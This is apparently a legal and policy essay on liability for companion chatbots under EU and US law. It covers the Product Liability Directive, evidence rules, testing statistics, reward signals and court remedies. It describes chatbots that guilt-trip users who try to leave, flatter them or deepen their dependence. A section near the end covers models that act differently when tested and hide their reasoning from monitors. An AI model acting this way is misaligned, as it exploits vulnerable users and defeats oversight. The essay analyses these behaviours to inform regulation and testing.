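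Industry groups object for different reasons. DigitalEurope's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) opposed prescriptive design rules and a longer blacklist, arguing that they would duplicate existing law. This objection is reasonable for social media but weak for companion chatbots, which are largely outside Article 25 and fall under the AI Act's ban only if significant harm is likely. The think tank ITIF (2026) calls "addictive design" a made-up category without clinical evidence and says the definition could cover any engaging book. That is a serious objection to the off switch, but it doesn't apply to Article 10, which depends on manipulation, not addiction.

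Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, is more worried about enforcement, since the harm happens in private conversations and affects users unevenly. He adds that a clinical study of those harms would legally make the chatbot a medical device, which discourages the research regulators need. He proposes independent ratings of companion chatbots, modelled on Europe's crash-test programme for cars, along with a duty of care and limits on advertising in emotional conversations. Ratings would work well for farewells because testers can repeat them easily, but months of despair are much harder to simulate.

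The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would give children stronger protection (it is unrelated to the American bill of the same name). Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would require companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Forgetting those conversations would make a chatbot less like a friend, but the exception matters because it would be dangerous for a chatbot to forget that a minor had mentioned suicidal thoughts. Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models.

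### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, whether installed or used over the internet. OpenAI therefore could not argue in Europe, as it has in the United States, that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

OpenAI could argue more narrowly that a chatbot's advice not to tell one's family is information. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Under the old law, in *Krone-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice rejected a claim by a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. The author had meant minutes, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The man could reply that he is complaining about software that kept answering his messages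 in a harmful way, not about a published text. His argument seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, and any ability it has to learn after sale. A manufacturer that still controls the product through updates also remains responsible for defects that appear later. These rules would cover a chatbot that became more flattering after an update or more harmful as its memory of a user grew.

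The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. Psychosis and depression qualify if a doctor certifies them, even without a physical injury. Guilt and lost sleep don't qualify, so the woman in the goodbye case again has no claim. It is doubtful whether dependence on a chatbot qualifies, because the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which the preamble mentions as a guide, includes gaming disorder but no equivalent for chatbots. ITIF's point about missing diagnoses is therefore stronger here than against the Digital Fairness Act.

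### Evidence and presumptions

The man in the long-conversation case must prove the defect, his damage and the link between them, but the directive helps him in several ways.

Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. He could ask for test results on long conversations and records of the reward signals. American plaintiffs already get broad access to such documents if their suit survives a motion to dismiss, but claimants in many European countries have had little power to get them.

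The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The AI Act's ban on manipulation might count as such a rule, in which case a regulator's decision that the company breached it would give the claimant much of the proof they need.

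The court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. This presumption may not help claimants much, because self-harm has many causes and most people who talk to a flattering chatbot do not harm themselves.

Another presumption, which could matter more, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that the product is likely to be defective, or that the defect is likely to have caused the harm. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence of an earlier illness.

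How much this helps depends on the meaning of "likely". In the earlier hypothetical under American law, all ten victims lost because each had only a 40% chance of having been spared. They would also lose in Europe if "likely" means more than 50%, but they might win if a court accepts a substantial possibility. In Germany, where judges normally require near-certainty, the presumption could do no more than lower the standard of proof to the American one.

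The company has a defence if it can show that the defect came from complying with a legal requirement, or that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed it. After OpenAI's public statements in 2025 about sycophancy and long conversations, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known of those risks. A court can reduce the man's compensation if his own fault contributed to the harm, but the company can't exclude liability in its terms of service.

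| Issue | New EU directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot a product? | Yes, as software, though "information" is excluded | Disputed |
| Proving a defect | Less safety than people may expect or the law requires | Varies by state; many require a safer alternative design |
| Company records | Disclosure once the claim is plausible | Broad access after a motion to dismiss fails |
| Proving causation | Claimant's burden, eased by presumptions | More likely than not |
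| Psychological harm alone | Covered if medically recognised | Most states limit it |
| Possible award | Compensation, usually modest | Often larger, sometimes with punitive damages |

The man's case would therefore be easier to bring in Europe than in most American states. California may be an exception, because the company there must justify its design once a plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury. Damages would probably be lower in Europe, however, so families may still prefer to sue in San Francisco if they can, as the Lebanese parents of Mathias Habib have done.

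If a companion app runs on another company's model, the claimant could sue the app's maker and, if the model itself was defective, the model's developer. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable. Volunteers who release free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial companion is not.

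### Which chatbots the new rules cover

The old law still governs products already on the market by 9 December 2026. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, so OpenAI could argue that it is an old product. But a product counts as newly released if an update or continued learning substantially changes it and increases its risks. Replacing the underlying model might qualify, while a small adjustment to its tone probably would not. If the man's conversations began in October 2026 and continued into the spring, a court might have to determine which version caused the damage.

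Each member state must also write the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. There appears to be no complete public list of states that have finished. If a state misses the deadline, the man could not rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company there. National judges would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and he might be able to claim compensation from the state.

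The Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Its 2022 proposal would have let courts presume a link between a company's carelessness and what its AI system produced. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. The withdrawal makes little difference to the man, because the product directive gives him similar help. It matters more to people whose losses that directive doesn't cover, such as a user who spent his savings because a chatbot encouraged him to. They have to prove negligence under national laws that differ across the 27 member states, which is why DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want the EU to try again.

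## What the legal standards would demand of training and testing

To win a negligence case in Europe or the United States, an injured user has to show what a careful company would have done differently. No statute or ruling in either place appears to prescribe a reward signal for chatbots or limit how often a chatbot may plead with a departing user. Engineers therefore have to work out most duties from general standards such as unfairness and defective design.

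In the table, "settled" means legislation already imposes the duty, "pleaded" means plaintiffs have asked a court to recognise it, and "inferred" means it seems to follow from a general standard.

| Engineering step | Main legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Have a protocol for suicidal users | California and New York companion laws | Settled for companion chatbots |
| Stop guilt-tripping minors who try to leave | Washington's HB 2225 | Settled from January 2027, unless a court blocks it |
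| Stop pleading with adults who try to leave | Unfairness; EU ban on aggressive practices | Inferred |
| Avoid reward signals based on engagement | Design defect; negligence | Pleaded |
| Train the model to handle crises and delusions | Design defect; negligence | Pleaded |
| Limit memory and human-like characters | Design defect | Pleaded; the EU has proposed limits for minors |
| Test long conversations and vulnerable users | Reasonable care; precautions under the AI Act | Inferred |
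| Monitor the chatbot after release | EU liability for defects that appear later | Liability settled for new products; the duty to monitor is inferred |
| Record the alternatives the company rejected | Risk-utility test; EU disclosure rules | Inferred |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general testing duty. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice counts harmful manipulation among those risks, but uses the term for influence on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of this kind, which measured how well a version without safeguards could run an influence campaign. A model that did badly on this test could still use emotional appeals to keep subscribers from ending a conversation.

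### The reward signal

The choice of reward signal probably matters most, and plaintiffs have begun to challenge it in court. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists a mother's June 2026 suit under the headline claim that ChatGPT put engagement ahead of addressing suicide threats. No court has decided whether training for engagement is itself a defect.

User approval is the easiest training signal to defend, because a company can also learn from a thumbs-down that an answer was wrong. But Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering replies more highly, so a careful company that trained on approval would also measure flattery. Retention is harder to defend because the company gains from it whether or not the user does.

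A training signal based on longer-term benefit would come closer to what the law protects. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, offers a possible definition of that benefit: reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A company could ask users a week later whether they were glad they had stayed up talking, and train on the answers. Few users would reply, and the method would fail in the long-conversation case, because a man who thinks only the chatbot understands him may well be glad. Clinicians would have to rate conversations like his instead.

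OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, forbids them to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI. This is a good rule, but it doesn't bind the people who train the models. If they rewarded subscription renewals, a model could learn to behave as though revenue were its goal.

*Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recommends that courts make companies align pay and product goals with any order against them. Otherwise, a manager whose bonus depends on how long users spend in the app has a reason to resist a new reward signal. The paper also recommends "universal holdout" experiments, in which a company withholds a set of changes from some users for a long time and compares them with everyone else. A holdout group whose chatbot had no engagement tuning could provide the evidence about loneliness over months that the short experiments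 lack.

### Letting people leave

Pleas to stay are a narrower target for training. A company can generate thousands of simulated goodbyes, have a second model classify the replies, and reduce the reward whenever a reply pleads or teases.

The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh what the plea earns. In the earlier invented example, a needy reply raised the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points among the most susceptible users. If the classifier catches 80% of such replies, the penalty for each one it catches, measured in thumbs-up, must exceed:

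0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

With a smaller penalty, training would still favour pleading with those users. If the classifier detects guilt trips but not teasers, no penalty will be large enough, because the model can switch to teasers such as "I want to say one more thing".

Developers can also target teasers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 that reduced phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The notes don't include how common these phrases were before or after the update, and they concern responses in general rather than goodbyes specifically.

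Joshi and colleagues recommend simple exits and natural breaks in conversation. An app that closes the chat after a goodbye needs no classifier, but it would annoy people who say "goodnight" and then think of something else to say.

### Memory and character

A chatbot that remembers what a user has confided can use it to manipulate her. Chapman and colleagues suggest that courts could limit how chatbots store, partition or use memories within and across conversations. Partitioning seems the best of these options. The chatbot could still remember the user's job and her sister's name, but the app would withhold what she had said about being lonely whenever the model replied to a goodbye.

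OpenAI's rules also restrict the characters its models may play. One rule, which neither app developers nor users can override, forbids any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for human relationships. Its examples of violations include telling a lonely user that "talking to you makes me so happy". If a start-up used OpenAI's model to create a jealous girlfriend character, the character would violate this rule by discouraging the user from seeing friends.

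*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by an OpenAI employee, argues against giving the assistant a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death, because these would invite unhealthy dependence. That is sensible for ChatGPT's default personality, but it would rule out most companion apps. Joshi and colleagues would instead have users opt in to role-play and simulated emotion. Chapman and colleagues want the default version for minors to have no human-mimicking features.

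Defaults matter because most people never change them. But the woman in the goodbye case chose a companion and would have turned on its emotional expression, so protecting her would still require a rule about the plea.

### Crises, delusions and long conversations

A model also needs examples of how to respond to someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI extended its self-harm rules to delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. If a man says his neighbours are spying on him, for example, it can respond to his fear without agreeing that they are. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment.

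Examples involving despair are harder to write because a reply such as "I understand why you don't want to tell them" may be kind in a first conversation but dangerous in the fortieth. Testers therefore need to run long series of conversations with the same simulated user.

There is also a technical reason for this. According to OpenAI's rules, a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The system then drops part of it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The missing part could include the evening when the man first said he wanted to die. A test that scores only the first reply to an opening suicidal message would not detect this problem.

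A better test would have another model play the man over hundreds of sessions. Testers would insert the same sentence, such as "I think I'll tell my brother tonight", after 5, 500 and 5,000 messages. If the chatbot discouraged him in 1% of the early runs and 10% of the late ones, the company would have measured how far its safeguards weaken. No law expressly requires such a test, but a company that knows its safeguards can weaken over time, as OpenAI does, will find it hard to explain why it tested only short conversations.

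Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Anthropic called the result of its influence-campaign test inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A model playing a desperate man may give up his delusions after one sensible reply, when a real man might not.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a company simulates 300 farewells and finds no manipulative reply. If the chatbot's true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be:

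0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A chatbot that sends manipulative messages in 1% of farewells would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. So 300 clean tests rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives this limit approximately.) If the service handles ten million farewells a day, a 1% rate means 100,000 manipulative messages daily. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 300 tests can't show that.

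The Flourish app produced no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, but by the same calculation, its true rate could have been as high as 1.5%. That is still far below PolyBuzz's 59%.

The choice of simulated users matters as much as their number. If a chatbot pleads only with the most susceptible 2% of users, and with them only one time in ten, its overall rate is 0.2%, or 20,000 pleas a day. A test of 300 farewells from randomly chosen users would miss this behavior 55% of the time. If all 300 came from susceptible simulated users, the test would almost never miss it. This is the best argument for testing with vulnerable users, and it requires no extra test farewells.

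Larger samples are also cheap, at least for farewells. Running 30,000 simulated chats would cost $1,500 at an assumed five cents each, and if none failed, the limit would drop to about 1 in 10,000. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or system prompt. OpenAI's release notes list four changes to ChatGPT's Instant models between 22 January and 16 March 2026.

A court or regulator would still have to decide what failure rate is reasonable. A rate of zero is unrealistic for software that writes each reply anew, and regulators in other fields accept small failure rates. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, generally tolerates up to 30 insect fragments per 100 grams of peanut butter.

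One approach is to compare costs, as in the risk-utility test. At a rate of 1%, or 100,000 pleas a day, and seven cents of lost time per plea, users lose about $2.6 million a year. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the loss falls to about $26,000. A court that counted only lost time could therefore expect a large service to spend heavily to get from 1% to 1 in 10,000, but hardly anything to go further. For adults, 1 in 10,000 looks like a defensible standard, though a legislature might want a stricter one for children.

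This approach does not work for despair. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a million harmful replies to suicidal users leads to an injury valued at $10 million. Each such reply then has an expected cost of $10, about 140 times that of a plea. To keep the expected harm per conversation equally low, harmful replies could occur in only about 1 in 1.4 million conversations. Proving that rate would take more than four million conversations without a harmful reply, each of them months long, which nobody can run. For long conversations, a court would have to set aside pass rates and judge the company's precautions, including how it monitored real conversations and what it did when something went wrong.

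### What developers' results show

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of help. The company says it evaluates Claude for sycophancy and for how it handles conversations about suicide and self-harm.

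Anthropic's results for 2026 are mixed. In June it reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in some respects at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, had largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports mental-health results comparable to those of Opus 5.

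These findings help a plaintiff in one respect. Editing a system prompt costs almost nothing, so a company that could have reduced a danger that way will struggle to argue that the safer design was too expensive. The findings also suggest a problem for companion apps, because a start-up that builds on the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave out those instructions. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than the company's recent models to follow system prompts that told it to assert minor falsehoods, which could include a prompt like "Tell the user you have one more thing to say."

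OpenAI has published a more direct comparison, based on its own automated tests on difficult conversations. The version of GPT-5 released in October 2025 followed OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. On suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI made these improvements within about two months of launching GPT-5.

That is good evidence that a safer model was possible by October 2025. But Adam Raine died that April, so his parents would have to show that OpenAI could have done the same earlier. They might have a stronger case if they argued that OpenAI should have routed conversations showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI was doing this by September 2025, and it had released the first of those models in 2024, before Adam died. The parents would still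 have to show that the early reasoning models handled distress better than GPT-4o did.

Published rules are weaker evidence of feasibility than test results, because a company can want a behaviour without knowing how to produce it. OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully follow its rules. That admission also protects OpenAI against a claim that it deceived people by publishing the rules. A jury could treat the rules as evidence of what the company considered careful, but the rules alone don't set the legal standard.

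None of these results directly covers manipulative farewells. The summaries of the two September cards report on harmful requests, child safety and mental health, but give no rate for such farewells. The best evidence on that is still the independent audit of six companion apps. Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to design choices, even where nobody chose the exact words. That inference is reasonable, but a plaintiff would want to know what Flourish actually did.

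A company's own records could fill that gap. If engineers compared two reward signals and chose the one that produced more pleading, a record of the comparison would show that the alternative existed, what its drawbacks were and why they rejected it. A careful company should also want such records, since they may show that the safer-looking version failed suicidal users more often.

### Warmth, refusals and conflicting duties

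Many users want a warm chatbot, as the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal showed, and companies struggle to get the tone right. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, then less than three weeks later made its tone "more measured and grounded".

This objection is weak for farewells, because a chatbot can be warm and still let the user go, as in "Sleep well, I enjoyed talking to you." The objection is much stronger for flattery, because the same sentence can comfort one person and mislead another, and a model trained never to take the user's side would fail to support someone whose boss really is a bully.

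Companies might also react to liability by making their chatbots refuse to discuss anything painful. Anthropic rejects this approach in its rules, writing that unhelpfulness "is never trivially 'safe'". A person who mentions suicide and gets only a phone number may stop mentioning it. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses while having one of the lowest rates of refusing innocent requests among recent models, which is some evidence that a developer can avoid trading helpfulness for safety. But a test made up of single requests is weak evidence of whether a grieving user feels brushed off.

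Some duties conflict. To detect a crisis, a company has to monitor private conversations, which privacy law discourages. Deleting a chatbot's memories protects a lonely user from exploitation but may hide a suicidal user's history. Under the FTC's proposed statement on steering, even a well-meant change to a chatbot's answers could be deceptive if the company doesn't disclose it.

Most of these conflicts have workable answers. A company can disclose its safety training and keep crisis information separate from the data it uses for personalisation. The hardest choice is whether to alert someone when an adult asks the chatbot not to. Under OpenAI's rules for teenagers, its models should take extra care when a user asks them to keep unsafe behaviour secret. An adult has a stronger claim to privacy than a teenager, and a chatbot known to report people would lose the trust of those who most need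 to talk.

### Models that behave differently in tests

A good test result is weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because engineers had written software that detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. A language model could learn to behave better during tests without anyone programming it to, if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

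Under OpenAI's rules, a model should act as if its actions had real consequences, even when it is probably in a simulation. But a model that broke the other rules only outside tests might break this one too. Reading its written reasoning may not show whether it behaves differently outside tests, either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what that reasoning contains, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

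The best check is to sample real conversations after release, with names removed. If a chatbot passed 30,000 simulated farewells but pleaded with users to stay in 1% of real ones, a random sample of 300 real farewells would have a 95% chance of containing at least one plea. Such a difference between simulated and real conversations would be useful evidence in court and to an EU regulator looking for deceptive techniques.

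Monitoring can also work quickly. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content. Flattery is harder to flag than forbidden content, so a company would have to build a dedicated monitor for it.

### When tests become evidence

A company that tests thoroughly will find problems, and plaintiffs will ask for the results, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to test. In July 2026 Tech Justice Law announced a suit on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, alleging that OpenAI had ignored internal research. The best-known precedent involves the Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable, and in 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was badly burned. The judge reduced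 the award to $3.5 million.

Advising a company to avoid testing would usually be bad advice, because the company can still be liable for what a test would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products.

Still, the worry has some basis, because punitive damages generally require proof that the company knew of the danger. A company that didn't know can therefore owe less if it loses.

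The rules that exclude evidence of later safety improvements help companies less than they might expect. Many federal courts that exclude an improvement made after the injury still admit the tests or reports that led to it. The rules also apply only to improvements made after the plaintiff was injured. If OpenAI improved ChatGPT in October, they would apply in a suit by a user injured in August but not in a suit by one injured in December. There are now enough plaintiffs that the rules could apply to the same update in some suits but not in others.

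California's exception for strict liability comes from *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The state's supreme court thought a mass producer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unchanged just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial. The argument is even stronger for chatbots, since a company can update every user's copy at once. But it applies to fixing known problems, and a company can still be tempted not to look for new ones.

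Legislators could require every developer to run the same basic tests, so that none could gain by avoiding them. They could also keep some test results out of court, as Congress did in 2005 for certain reports that hospitals share to improve patient safety. That would encourage developers to be candid but deprive injured users of what may be their best evidence. Mandatory tests seem the better option, particularly for chatbots' responses to farewells, which are cheap to test.

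### Remedies that reach the model

Chapman and colleagues reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies and argue that damages alone rarely change an industry's behaviour, because profitable companies can absorb them. Their report is partly advocacy, since some of them work for Tech Justice Law, which represents several families suing OpenAI. Meetali Jain, Tech Justice Law's director, said in a press release that remedies must move companies away from designs centred on maximising engagement or sycophancy.

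The report recommends that courts prohibit unsafe features, including replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation. There are precedents for such changes. Honda and General Motors agreed to design changes in settlements over dangerous parts, and Meta agreed to change its advertising algorithms. But a federal injunction has to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, and "do not manipulate users" would not tell engineers which replies to prevent. An order to keep manipulative farewells below 1 in 10,000, on a test both sides had agreed on, would be much clearer. It would still face the free-speech objection that the court was regulating what the chatbot says.

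Someone then has to check that the company complies. Chapman and colleagues want a senior compliance officer inside the company and an independent monitor outside it, with regular audits. They also want a public repository of documents from the litigation and legal protection for independent researchers. An auditor who could see only the finished chatbot could count its pleas, but would need training records to find out whether the reward signal still favoured them. The order should therefore give auditors access to those records.

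The paper leaves out two common remedies. It doesn't recommend employee training, which the FTC has often required, because nobody has shown that training improves design. It also rejects remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, since people who face constant requests stop reading them. This counts against using a pop-up to ask users whether the companion may express sadness when they say goodbye.

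The most drastic remedy is to order a company to delete a model. The FTC has done this since its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. In a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the FTC ordered the company to delete both the images collected by a facial recognition system and any algorithms developed from them.

Those deletion orders punish companies for obtaining data unlawfully, so they don't fit a chatbot that learned to plead from a badly chosen reward signal, unless the company also trained it on conversations it had no right to use, such as children's. Deletion is also hard to verify, as Chapman and colleagues concede, because a company may keep copies of the model or later models built from it. An order to retrain the model and phase out the old version would usually be better, and kinder to users attached to the old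 version.

Deleting a model could even hurt other plaintiffs. Experts who want to replay a dead user's messages need the model that answered them, so a court that ordered a company to destroy GPT-4o would destroy evidence in dozens of pending cases. Chapman and colleagues suggest that when companies have to delete data, courts could first cut off developers' access and let researchers study the data. The same arrangement would work for a model.
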